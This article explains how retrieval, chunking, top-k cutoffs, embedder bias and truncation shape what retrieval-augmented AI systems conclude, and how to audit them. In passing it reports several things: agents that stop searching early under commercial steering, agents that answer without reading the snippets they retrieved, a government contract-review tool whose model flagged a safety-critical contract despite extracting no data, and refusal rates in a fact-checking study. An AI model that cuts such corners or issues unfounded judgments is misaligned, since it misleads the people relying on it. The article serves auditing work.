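# How retrieval and chunking shape what AI systems conclude, and how to audit them

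## How a retrieval system decides what a model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. For each question, a search component fetches passages from a collection, and software places them in the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations. Companies use the method to answer questions from their own files, and AI search engines apply it to the web. A model that works this way is called a retrieval-augmented model, and the whole collection it can search is called its corpus.

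The model reads very little of that corpus. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) built a fairly ordinary system over 40,181 passages from the medical literature, which their software cut into 45,491 pieces. For each question, the model received ten of them, about one in 4,500. Those ten are the retrieved set, and the other 45,481 are the excluded pool. The excluded pool can contain a piece that contradicts the answer, with no sign of this in the answer itself.

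### One question through the pipeline

*Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant that has to explain a recent central-bank announcement. The corpus holds the policy statement, the main news-wire story, updated economic projections, the press-conference transcript, a record of the dissenting votes and later analyst commentary. The assistant answers from the statement and the wire story alone. Its answer is fluent and matches its sources but omits much of what happened.

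Information can be lost before anyone asks a question. Software first converts each document to plain text and cuts it into chunks, the pieces the system indexes and returns as units. A cut can separate a claim from its qualification, and changing only the chunk size can change the system's answers. Developers can set the chunk length, but common tools have defaults. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide lists a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with each chunk repeating 400 tokens of the one before. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations* lists 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 256.

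Some text never reaches the index. The pipeline in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) discards chunks of about 20 tokens or fewer, so the study records whether the correct answer survives this step. Such a filter might remove a one-line notice of a dissenting vote that was filed as its own document. Charts can also be lost. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older tool that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, lists images inside documents among the things the tool could not yet parse, so the tool would have missed projections published only as a chart.

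The system then indexes the chunks by their words, by their meaning, or both. The standard word-based method is BM25, which scores a chunk higher the more often it contains the query's words. It gives rare words extra weight and corrects for the chunk's length. Indexing by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system also computes an embedding for the query and usually compares it with each chunk's embedding by the cosine of the angle between them.

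OpenAI illustrates the difference with the query "When did we go to the moon?" and a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969. The two share no words, so a simple measure of word overlap gives 0%, while the embedding similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on word overlap and 28% on embedding similarity, so a word search that kept only one result would return it instead of the landing date. Embeddings are less reliable for drug names, gene identifiers and other strings that need an exact match, so Bal and Puhan also tested a hybrid. It merges the two rankings by scoring each chunk on its position in both lists. The developer chooses the weights (here 0.4 for BM25 and 0.6 for embeddings), and a chunk that ranks low in the more heavily weighted list may drop out of the results.

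The system may also rewrite the query. OpenAI lets developers turn on automatic rewriting, which is off by default. One of its examples shortens "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" to "safety regulations for hazardous materials". Without the word "transporting", the search no longer favors rules about transport over rules about storage. The search result includes the rewritten query, but the change will go unnoticed unless someone checks.

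Next the system scores the chunks against the query and keeps the k highest, the rule that engineers call top-k. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes this step as the "primary decision-making component" of the whole system. The decision is often a default. OpenAI returns at most ten chunks unless the developer asks for more, up to 50. LlamaIndex, a widely used toolkit, returns two, according to a forum reply to praveenks30, in *How does smaller chunk size help?*

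The system excludes the eleventh chunk even if its score is close to the tenth's. Because chunks overlap, ten consecutive 800-token chunks from one document contain only 4,400 tokens of distinct text, not 8,000. The policy statement and the wire story, which repeat each other, could fill all ten places. A developer can also set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns that a high one may exclude useful chunks. Some software also caps the total length. OGX's *Vector Stores Configuration* gives a default limit of 4,000 tokens, enough for five 800-token chunks.

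Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together and reorders the candidates. In Bal and Puhan's version, the first search supplied 30 candidates and the reranker kept ten. The share of useful chunks among the ten rose from 0.81 to 0.85, while coverage of the needed information fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Both differences are small enough to be noise. A reranker scores only the candidates it receives, so if the first search ranked the record of dissents 31st, the reranker never scored it.

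Finally, the model answers. Bal and Puhan prompted it to use only the supplied documents and to report insufficient evidence if they fell short. That is a reasonable guard against invention, but it does little to prevent omission, because the statement and the wire story contain enough to write an answer. The dissenting votes were left out because of the ranking and some default settings that a developer had accepted, perhaps months earlier, without anyone deciding to omit them.

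### Agents that search more than once

A research agent is a model that runs its own searches over several rounds, chooses what to open and decides when to stop. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared an agent of this kind with fixed pipelines. The pipelines read the top five chunks where that setting applied, while the agent could make up to 80 model calls per question.

Extra searches improve accuracy. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) reports accuracy on 200 questions under a fixed number of searches: 18.5% with none, 34% with one, 43% with two and 47% with four. But the agent's decision to stop now partly determines how much the model reads, as k did before, and that decision depends on what the agent has already found. The system in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) stops when it judges its evidence sufficient, or after 20 rounds. On three of four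 benchmarks, it finished at least 82.8% of questions within five rounds. The paper notes that a verdict of "sufficient" does not guarantee complete evidence.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the presentation of results can affect what an agent chooses, though it studied shopping rather than document retrieval. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a high reasoning setting, searched catalogs of 2,112 products spread over 88 results pages. With neutral presentation, it bought the best product in 90% of runs. With sponsored placement, biased ranking and other commercial steering, it never bought the best product in 50 runs, and each time it stopped on the first page with an acceptable one. The agent was clearly able to search further, but nothing on the first page gave it a reason to.

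### Measuring what a search missed

The same four counts describe how good a retrieved set is, whether it came from one search or twenty. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages, 100 of them relevant to the question, and the search returns 50.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Excluded | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of all relevant passages that the search found: 40 / 100 = 40%.
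- **Precision** is the share of found passages that are relevant: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- **Richness** is the share of the whole corpus that is relevant: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
- **Elusion rate** is the share of the excluded passages that are in fact relevant: 60 / 9,950, or about 0.6%.

This search missed most of the evidence even though its elusion rate was only 0.6%. Oard and Webber (2013) warn in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that when a large collection contains few relevant documents, a search can find none of them and still have low elusion. Here, the rate would have been only about 1% even if all 50 retrieved passages had been irrelevant.

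Precision also misleads, because people can measure it without checking what the search missed. Filling in the top row of the table requires reading only 50 passages, while the bottom row requires reading the other 9,950, or a sample of them. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found only 20%, but their results looked fine because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

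Lawyers have had to deal with the problem of documents that a search leaves unread. In US civil litigation, each side must search its own files and hand over what the other side properly requests, and the requesting side cannot look through those files itself. Because collections can run to millions of documents, many parties use technology-assisted review (TAR), also known as predictive coding, in which software ranks or classifies documents based on human decisions or instructions. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes the common form, continuous active learning. The software scores the collection and sends the highest-scoring documents to human reviewers, who mark each one responsive or not. It then uses those decisions to rescore the rest, and the cycle repeats until few responsive documents turn up. This leaves behind the documents that a reviewer rejected and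 those that no person opened. The unopened documents correspond to those that a retrieval system never passes to its model, and the model's users are in much the same position as the requesting side.

### Why faithfulness and citation checks miss omissions

Developers of retrieval-augmented models mostly test them with other measures. A standard one is faithfulness, which *AI Assurance* (2026) defines as whether the retrieved context grounds the response. Citation checks are finer-grained. According to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), most of them test whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Both measures help catch fabricated claims, but the central-bank answer passes both because neither examines the material that retrieval excluded.

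Bal and Puhan's results show the blindness in numbers. Across their five retrieval methods, coverage of the needed information ranged from 0.775 to 0.887. Faithfulness hardly moved: 0.893 for the method with the worst coverage and 0.897 for the one with the best. The highest faithfulness score, 0.978, went to a control that received no documents at all, since an answer cannot contradict an empty context. (One model, GPT-4o-mini, both wrote and graded the answers, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

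*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how retrieval affects the cited briefs a small model writes. The model answered 63 research questions, each taken from a real paper, and the sources that paper cited were treated as the correct ones. The model received those sources in one condition and relied on its own search results in the other. At the longest excerpt length, faithfulness was 0.58 in both conditions, though a second automatic grader found the two close rather than equal. But the briefs cited 60% of the correct sources in the first condition and 40% in the second, a difference that a developer measuring only faithfulness would have missed.

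Coverage scores like Bal and Puhan's detect omissions, but they need questions with known answers. Joshi and colleagues point out that companies' own systems typically lack relevance labels for each query, and that their indexes can exceed 100 million passages and change constantly. Labeling only the retrieved passages would not solve this, because those labels provably cannot bound how much relevant material lies outside the retrieved set. Users have even less information. By default, OpenAI's *File search* tool returns the answer with its file citations but not the search results, so users may not see the passages that the model received but did not cite, let alone those that retrieval excluded.

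### Missing documents, missed searches and ignored passages

An answer may leave out the dissenting votes for any of three reasons: nobody loaded the record of the vote into the corpus, the record was there but the search did not return it, or the search returned it but the model did not use it. The answer reads the same in each case, but the first requires acquiring documents, the second repairing the search, and the third changing how the model reads. This section covers the second case.

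With a test set the three come apart. Chaganti ruled out the first by building a corpus that contained every correct source, and then split the remaining loss with an identity:

citation recall = retrieval recall × utilization

Retrieval recall is the share of the correct sources that the search returned, and utilization is the share of those that the model went on to cite. The search returned less than half of the correct sources and the model cited most of those, so the larger loss happened in the search. In other cases, the problem is the reading step. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) found agents that retrieved snippets and then answered without opening them. Forcing these agents to read raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points in the runs where they would otherwise have skipped reading.

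A search can miss a passage for two reasons, which *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls unreachable (no query would have made the retriever return the passage) and unasked (some query would have, but the agent never issued it). On 1,000 questions that require facts from several documents, a strong agent was missing a required passage in 66–69% of its wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. The researchers then gave the agent a running list of unanswered sub-questions, without changing the corpus or the retriever. Wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 with one embedding model and from 383 to 274 with the other, so the retriever could have returned much of the missing evidence in the original runs if the agent had issued the right queries.

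Accuracy rose much less, from 44.9% to 50.2% in the first case and from 42.3% to 42.8% in the second, because the agent now more often settled a sub-question too early or declined to answer. Finding the passage was necessary but often not enough for a correct answer. Like any attempt to search again for what a first search missed, the experiment can show that a passage was reachable but can't show that one was unreachable, because a better query might still find it.

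## Retrievers that favour the answers they already know

Retrievers leave some passages out of the results because of what they learned before anyone indexed the corpus. Many embedding models are built from language models, which learn facts from their training text. Given a query about the most popular programming language, such a model may already associate the question with one language and score passages about it higher than passages about other languages. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, call this search-by-answer bias.

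The bias does little harm when a question has one right answer and the model can give it without searching, though search is hardly needed in that case. It can do more harm when a question has several right answers, such as the possible treatments for an illness, or when the right answer has changed since the model was trained.

### A familiar answer against the right relation

The researchers took simple facts from a public collection. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Mukul Roy, country of citizenship and India. They turned each fact into a query, in this case "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", and wrote one-sentence passages for the retriever to choose between.

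In the object contrast, the retriever ranks "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". The passages differ only in the country. The Bulgaria passage is false, but it addresses the query just as directly, and the retriever's job is to find what the corpus says on the question, not to decide what is true. A retriever that ignored the country would rank each passage first about half the time.

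In the relation–object conflict, the retriever ranks "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" against "Mukul Roy died in India", which mentions the familiar country but not citizenship. A retriever that ranked passages by their relevance to the query would always rank the citizenship passage higher.

Avigad and colleagues ran both tests on eight embedding-based retrievers, with 1,000 examples for each. They also measured how strongly each retriever's underlying model expected the familiar answer. They gave it a sentence with the country missing, "Mukul Roy is a citizen of …", and compared the probabilities of the two countries:

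expectation = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

They kept only examples where this number was positive. Then they checked whether a higher number went with a larger score advantage for the passage that named India.

| Retriever | Object contrast: correlation | Object contrast: familiar answer ranked first | Conflict: correlation | Conflict: wrong relation ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
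| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

It did for all eight, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52 in the object contrast and 0.13 to 0.30 in the conflict. These correlations are modest, since even 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the score differences.

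The preference rates are more striking, especially in the last column, but they depend heavily on which wrong relation the researchers chose. For queries about a subject's country, the competing sentence might say that the subject was founded there, which many users would accept as a useful result. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the competing sentence in 97.7% of those examples. It never did so for queries about diplomatic relations, where the competing sentence was about a shared border. The correlations are more consistent across relations. When the researchers looked at one relation at a time, 84 of 91 correlations were positive in the object contrast and 75 of 91 in the conflict.

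The test sentences are much simpler than real passages, which are longer and mention many names. The researchers also used only answers that the model processes as a single token, and only examples where the model already favoured the recorded answer. So the rates don't show how often the bias changes results in ordinary use.

A further test used real text and questions with several correct answers. For each question, the researchers compared one correct answer that the retriever's underlying model ranked among its five most likely words with correct answers that it ranked below twentieth. They checked where evidence for each appeared in the top 100 results. Every retriever tested favoured the answer its model ranked as more likely. This comparison holds the question constant, but a well-known answer may also have more or clearer passages written about it, so some of the gap may come from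 the corpus.

Whatever the cause, lesser-known answers are the most likely to fall below a top-10 cutoff. The model then writes an accurate, well-cited response that lists only the famous ones. BM25, which matches words, hasn't learned any answers to favour, which is one argument for keeping it in a hybrid search. But it offers less protection if a language model writes the query.

### Searching with a passage the model wrote

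Some systems put an expected answer into the query on purpose. In HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that passage's embedding. The made-up passage should resemble real ones more than a short question does, so the search should find relevant documents even if the passage contains errors.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, suspected that the method works mainly when the model already knows the answer. They tested this on three fact-checking datasets with seven language models. Another model checked whether each made-up passage contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. In most settings, more than 40% of claims had such a passage, and in one setting 83.5% did.

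On claims that had to be checked against Wikipedia, a search with the claim alone found 26.8% of the correct evidence in its top five results. When passages written by GPT-4o-mini were added to the search, it found 40% if the passage already contained some of the evidence and 23.4% if it didn't. These results suggest that average gains on public test sets overstate how much HyDE helps with new or obscure subjects, where people most need a search. They don't show that HyDE hurts when the model lacks the answer, because the 26.8% covers all claims, and claims the model knows nothing about may be harder for any search.

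*HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, describes a complete fact-checking system that searches this way. For each claim, a language model writes eight short fact-checking articles. BM25 uses the claim and the articles to pull 10,000 sentences from a collection of web documents. The system then reranks those sentences against the average of nine embeddings, one for the claim and one for each article, and keeps the top ten. A model writes a question for each of the ten, and a final model reads the question-and-answer pairs and gives a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The made-up articles helped the search only a little, raising the similarity between its results and human-written evidence from 0.26 to 0.28.

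### Different evidence, similar verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested what happens when those articles are written to argue for or against a claim. They ran a smaller version of HerO on 500 claims four times, changing only the language model's prompt. One run used the original prompt, and the other three used prompts for articles that supported the claim, refuted it, or presented both sides.

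The retrieved documents changed a good deal between runs. For each pair of runs, the researchers divided the number of documents that both retrieved by the number that at least one retrieved. This overlap ranged from 0.42, between the supporting and refuting runs, to 0.56, between the refuting and balanced runs. They describe about half of the documents as unique to each perspective, which makes the change sound larger than it was. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.42 means they share about 59% of their entries, and 0.56 means about 72%.

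The verdicts barely changed. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of claims and adds a run in which the model judged the claims without retrieval. The score in the last column combines the correctness of the verdict with the quality of the evidence.

| Articles | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 142 | 334 | 12 | 12 | 0.518 |
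| Supporting | 162 | 314 | 12 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Refuting | 142 | 330 | 12 | 16 | 0.49 |
| Balanced | 141 | 334 | 16 | 9 | 0.522 |
| No retrieval | 99 | 133 | 235 | 33 | n/a |

Supporting articles produced 20 more "supported" verdicts, or 4% of the claims. With refuting articles, there were four fewer refutations.

One likely reason is that the evidence was redundant. The lists shared most of their entries, and Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the documents that differed may have said much the same thing. Every query includes the claim itself, and articles for and against it mention the same people and events. One example in the paper is a false claim that a US congressman had been part of a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud. Three of the supporting articles each blamed a different company, and none blamed the one in the retrieved evidence. Yet all four runs found sentences about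 the right company, and two of them ranked near the top every time.

The model might also have relied on what it already knew, but the run without retrieval gives only weak support for this. On its own, the model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims, and its verdicts matched the full system's only 31% of the time. So the full system wasn't just repeating what the model would have said without retrieval, though the model's knowledge could still have affected how it read the evidence.

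The measure is also coarse because the table counts only verdicts of each kind, so a claim that moves from "supported" to "refuted" cancels out one that moves the other way. The scores suggest this happened. With refuting articles, the verdict totals differ from the original run by only four claims, but the score fell by 0.028, equivalent to about 14 claims. Some of that drop may come from poorer evidence rather than changed verdicts. In the hospice example, which the researchers chose because its verdicts differed, the four runs gave three different verdicts. The two that agreed on "refuted" gave different reasons, one that the company had been sold before the fraud and the other that the congressman wasn't involved in it. A claim-by-claim comparison would show how stable the verdicts were, but the paper reports only totals.

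In the supporting run, the model also sometimes refused to write. Asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied that it couldn't assist. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with two to five claims in each of the other runs. Bakke and Heggelund attribute the refusals partly to the model's belief that a claim is false and partly to safeguards against harmful content, and their counts don't distinguish the two causes. The refusals probably had little effect on the search, because the model refused only 214 of 4,000 articles, an average of two or three of the eight for each affected claim. But the researchers propose deliberately searching for evidence on both sides as a remedy, and refusals would make that search less thorough on the side the model wouldn't argue.

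### How an embedder's skew reaches the answer

A factual claim usually has one correct verdict, which different pieces of evidence can support. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) instead studied questions that could have several reasonable answers. Some asked for a person, such as a famous athlete who broke multiple records, where both men and women fit the description. Others asked the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to a political question. A skew in the answers therefore shows up only across many questions.

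The researchers scored skew from −1 to 1. On the questions about people, −1 means every result is a man and 1 means every result is a woman. On the political questions, −1 is fully liberal and 1 is fully conservative. The embedder, the model that computes the embeddings, initially leaned toward men (−0.25) and liberal views (−0.43). The researchers retrained it in 120 ways to lean in the other direction by varying amounts, then connected 40 of these embedders to six language models. Each system retrieved one document per question.

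The skew of the answers rose in a straight line with the skew of the embedder:

answer skew = s × embedder skew + model skew + remainder

Here s is the sensitivity, or how strongly the language model follows the retrieved document. The model skew is the skew the language model shows without any document, and the remainder covers other effects, such as that of an irrelevant document. Sensitivity was high for the questions about people, but lower for the political questions, where it varied between models.

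Because the language models had their own skew, a neutral embedder usually didn't produce balanced answers. On the questions about people, answers were balanced only when the embedder's skew was between 0.32 and 0.38, which is roughly two documents about women for every one about a man. On the political questions, the balancing point ranged from −0.22 to 0.53 depending on the model, and one other model responded so little to the embedder's skew that no embedder could balance its answers. A developer who tests only the embedder and finds it neutral can therefore still end up with a skewed system, and may have to start again after changing the language model.

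Where correction worked, an embedder with only 109 million parameters offset the skew of a language model with 405 billion. On the questions about people, it did so with almost no loss in search quality. But the political prompt told the model to answer from the context, which encourages it to follow the document. The setup also had only two groups per topic and one document per question.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the test to two, three and five documents. They found that the skew of the answers was roughly a weighted sum of the skews at each position in the list. This sum predicted the results for new document mixes well in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents. Each position counted for less as the list grew.

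Their baseline figures show that retrieval can create a skew as well as reduce one. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose without documents between a man and a woman who both fit a description, it was close to balanced, at −0.07. With one retrieved document its skew was −0.80, the same as the retriever's, and with five it was still −0.66. On political questions the same model started at −0.72, and one document from a more balanced collection brought it to −0.30. Retrieval also made some models answer questions they had mostly refused. Gemma 2 9B refused 89% of the political questions without documents and 15.5% with one.

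Zhao and colleagues then used the weights to choose documents that would balance the answers. For Llama with two documents, this moved the gender skew from −0.80 to 0.02, but the documents were somewhat less relevant. For Gemma on political questions, the skew barely changed, going from −0.145 to −0.155.

In these experiments the answers followed the documents, but in the fact-checking experiment the verdicts mostly did not change. The difference probably comes from the questions. Here the documents supported different but acceptable answers, so the model had little basis for rejecting them. A skewed retriever is therefore most likely to affect requests such as "name some leading researchers" or "what are the arguments about this policy?", where users are also least likely to notice.

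### What rewriting the query does to a retriever's preferences

Developers who can't retrain a retriever can still change the query. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces four other preferences of embedding-based retrievers, which tend to favour passages that are short, reuse the query's exact words, give the answer early or repeat the name in question. For each preference, they ran 200 pairs of passages through six retrievers. Both passages in a pair contained the answer, but they differed in that one feature. The researchers measured the preference with a t-statistic, which is the average score gap divided by its standard error, so zero means no preference.

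Simple rewriting by a language model reduced the average from 8.72 to 4.02, a fall of 54%. HyDE reduced it to 6.95. Query2doc, which adds a made-up passage to the original query instead of replacing it, reduced it to 6.15. But the results for the two methods that use made-up passages varied widely between retrievers. Query2doc cut the figure for a retriever called DRAGON from 10.72 to 4.58 and raised it for another, CoCoDR, from 4.09 to 7.89. HyDE raised CoCoDR's to 7.66. (The text also lists RetroMAE as an increase under Query2doc, but its figures, 8.28 and 7.62, show a small decrease.)

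Simple rewriting looks best in these averages, but much of its advantage may come from noisier scores. A t-statistic falls when the average gap shrinks or when the gaps vary more. After simple rewriting, the retrievers' scores followed the answer's position and the repetition of names more closely than before. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the rewritten queries mostly made the scores noisier and left the underlying preferences in place.

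A harder test supports them. It used 250 pairs of passages, in which one passage had all four attractive features but no answer, and the other had the answer surrounded by unrelated text. CoCoDR ranked the passage with the answer higher in 2% of pairs with the original query, 3.6% after simple rewriting and 20% with HyDE. HyDE therefore made CoCoDR rank the right passage first ten times as often, even though it nearly doubled the retriever's measured bias and still left it wrong in 80% of pairs. A developer who looked only at the bias score would have rejected HyDE for this retriever.

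The experiment measured only the retriever's scores, so it doesn't show whether any of these changes affected a final answer. It also didn't test search-by-answer bias, which HyDE could plausibly make worse because it writes the model's expected answer into the query.

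## How cutting documents into chunks changes answers

Even a retriever with no preference between answers can mislead, because it returns chunks, and the chunking software has already fixed where each one ends. Here is a contract clause, invented for illustration:

> The Customer may terminate this Agreement at any time by giving 30 days' written notice. This right does not apply during the first 24 months of the term.

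Suppose a chunk ends after the first sentence. Six months into the contract, someone at the customer asks, "Can we terminate the agreement, and how much notice do we have to give?" The first sentence matches the question almost word for word. The second contains neither "terminate" nor "notice", and the rest of its chunk is about something else, such as late fees. The retriever returns the first chunk and ranks the second below the cutoff. The model then answers that the customer can leave on 30 days' notice and cites the clause. The answer is wrong, but anyone who checks the cited chunk will find support for it.

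The same thing can happen to a real statute. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) gives an example from section 112 of the German Civil Code. Its first sentence lets a minor with the right permissions run a business and make the contracts the business involves. The next sentence excludes transactions that need a family court's approval. One of the chunking methods in the study separated these sentences, even though it uses a language model to choose sensible boundaries. The split could affect only the ranking in this study, because a match on any chunk returned the whole section, whereas a standard system returns only the matching chunk.

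### Reading only the first pages

Some software skips the search and gives the model only the start of each document. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used such a tool on contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, finished the first version on his second day there. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and reported on it that June.

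The tool used older OpenAI models, first to extract details such as the contract's number and value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the code gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of the document at both steps. That is usually fewer than 2,000 words of English, though the article says about 2,500. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

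One of these contracts paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices. The model entered "not found" in every field for this contract but flagged it anyway. Its stated reason was that it had no evidence of essential medical work and assumed the services were administrative.

The tool had other faults besides truncation. The model also flagged contracts for internet service, which it had identified correctly, because its instructions exempted only work that directly supported patient care. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. ProPublica doesn't report a run on the full texts, so it's unclear how many of the flags truncation caused.

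Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. He also said no contract ended without human review. VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said VA employees reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but this doesn't establish that the VA canceled them because the tool flagged them. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

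Cutting a document off at a fixed length selects one chunk by its position, regardless of the question. A decisive sentence after the cutoff never reaches the model, whereas a search might have found it. But truncation is much easier to audit than search, because one line of code shows exactly which text the model never received.

Software can also cut off text after retrieving it. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raising the number of retrieved chunks from three to five increased the share of questions whose retrieved text contained the correct answer from 74.9% to 79.6%, but the share of exactly right answers fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The software cut prompts off at 512 tokens, and prompts with five chunks averaged 470. The question and a short instruction came after the retrieved text, so the cut may have removed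 the question itself from the longest prompts. The paper mentions truncation and the model's difficulty with longer prompts as possible causes of the drop, but doesn't separate their effects.

### Where the boundary falls

Software that splits text after a fixed number of characters often cuts in the middle of a sentence. *SciRet* (2026) found clean boundaries in 69% of chunks of scientific text split this way, and in 85% when the software grouped whole sentences. A clean boundary wouldn't have helped with the invented clause, because that cut falls between two sentences. To keep a rule with its exception, the software needs some information about how the document is organized.

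Statutes are already divided into numbered sections, which can serve as chunks. Prior and colleagues ran 525 questions from laypeople against the German Civil Code and measured recall, the share of relevant sections that appeared in the top ten results. Recall was highest, at 0.47, when the chunks were the code's own subsections, and 0.46 when they were whole sections. Fixed-size windows and model-chosen boundaries did worst. The model-chosen boundaries also took at least nine hours to prepare, compared with 51 seconds for whole sections. The researchers suggest that when a chunk covers several provisions, its single embedding averages them, so it matches the general topic better than the one provision the question needs.

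The comparison somewhat favors splitting by section, because the answer key also lists sections. Even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections. Cross-references may be part of the reason, since none of the methods follows them. Section 437, for example, sets out a buyer's remedies for defective goods by referring to at least five other sections.

*StrucChunk* (2026) reports that splitting other legal texts at section boundaries instead of at a fixed size raised the top-five hit rate by 44.9%. For some questions, retrieval from fixed-size chunks could never succeed, however good the retriever, because no chunk could hold the section needed.

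Chunking can also delete text. In the systems-level study, the filter that drops very short chunks made 23 of 500 questions unanswerable with 80-token chunks and three with 140-token chunks, before any search took place. Both sizes are far below the commercial defaults, so the loss would probably be smaller in practice, though developers can only confirm this by checking.

### Overlap, chunk size and the amount of text

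Developers usually guard against bad boundaries with overlap, which repeats the end of one chunk at the start of the next. If the chunks in the invented example overlapped by one sentence, the second chunk would contain both the right to terminate and its exception.

Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested whether overlap between chunks improves answers. They used one retriever, one small language model and Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. They varied the chunking method, the chunk size (50 to 500 tokens), the overlap and the context length, which is how much retrieved text the prompt contains. The system added chunks in rank order until they reached the chosen context length, so chunk size didn't change how much the model read.

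Overlap made no measurable difference, and it has a cost. If each chunk repeats a share *r* of the previous one, the number of chunks grows by this factor:

growth = 1 / (1 − r)

An overlap of 20% means 1.25 times as many chunks to store and search. OpenAI's default of 50% doubles the number.

This result may not carry over to contracts. The answer to a factual question is often a name or a date, and a chunk boundary rarely separates it from anything important. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) had a model fill in a template about each court judgment, a task that draws on several parts of the text. A 50% overlap between chunks gave better precision than smaller or larger overlaps at every chunk size tested. With a 30% overlap, the model filled some fields with wrong information.

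Context length had a clearer effect in Bennani and Moslonka's experiment, but the best length depended on the measure. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, tended to be highest with about 500 tokens of context, stayed roughly level up to 2,500 and was 4–5% lower by 10,000. Exact matches with the reference answer peaked at about 2,500 tokens. The model could reply "NONE" if the context was insufficient, and did so for about 30% of questions at 500 tokens and 11% at 10,000. A developer who lengthens the context to get fewer refusals may therefore get more answers but lower average quality. The researchers expect quality to start declining at different lengths in different models, and theirs had only eight billion parameters.

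Many other comparisons fix the number of chunks rather than the amount of text, which gives larger chunks an advantage. *eSapiens's DEREK Module* (2025), for instance, reports that 1,000-token chunks had better recall than 500-token ones on three sets of contracts, but the larger chunks provided twice as much text. On privacy policies, the smaller chunks did better when the system returned only a few, even though they provided half as much text.

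### Answer accuracy in medicine and law

The largest differences in answers appeared in a small medical study, *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked a system built on textbook chapters 30 common questions about recovery from nose surgery, changing only the chunking. Two doctors rated the answers.

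| Chunking method | Fully accurate | At least partly accurate | Retrieval recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 4 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.40 |
| Grouped by topic | 9 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 0.75 |
| Split into single statements | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 0.71 |
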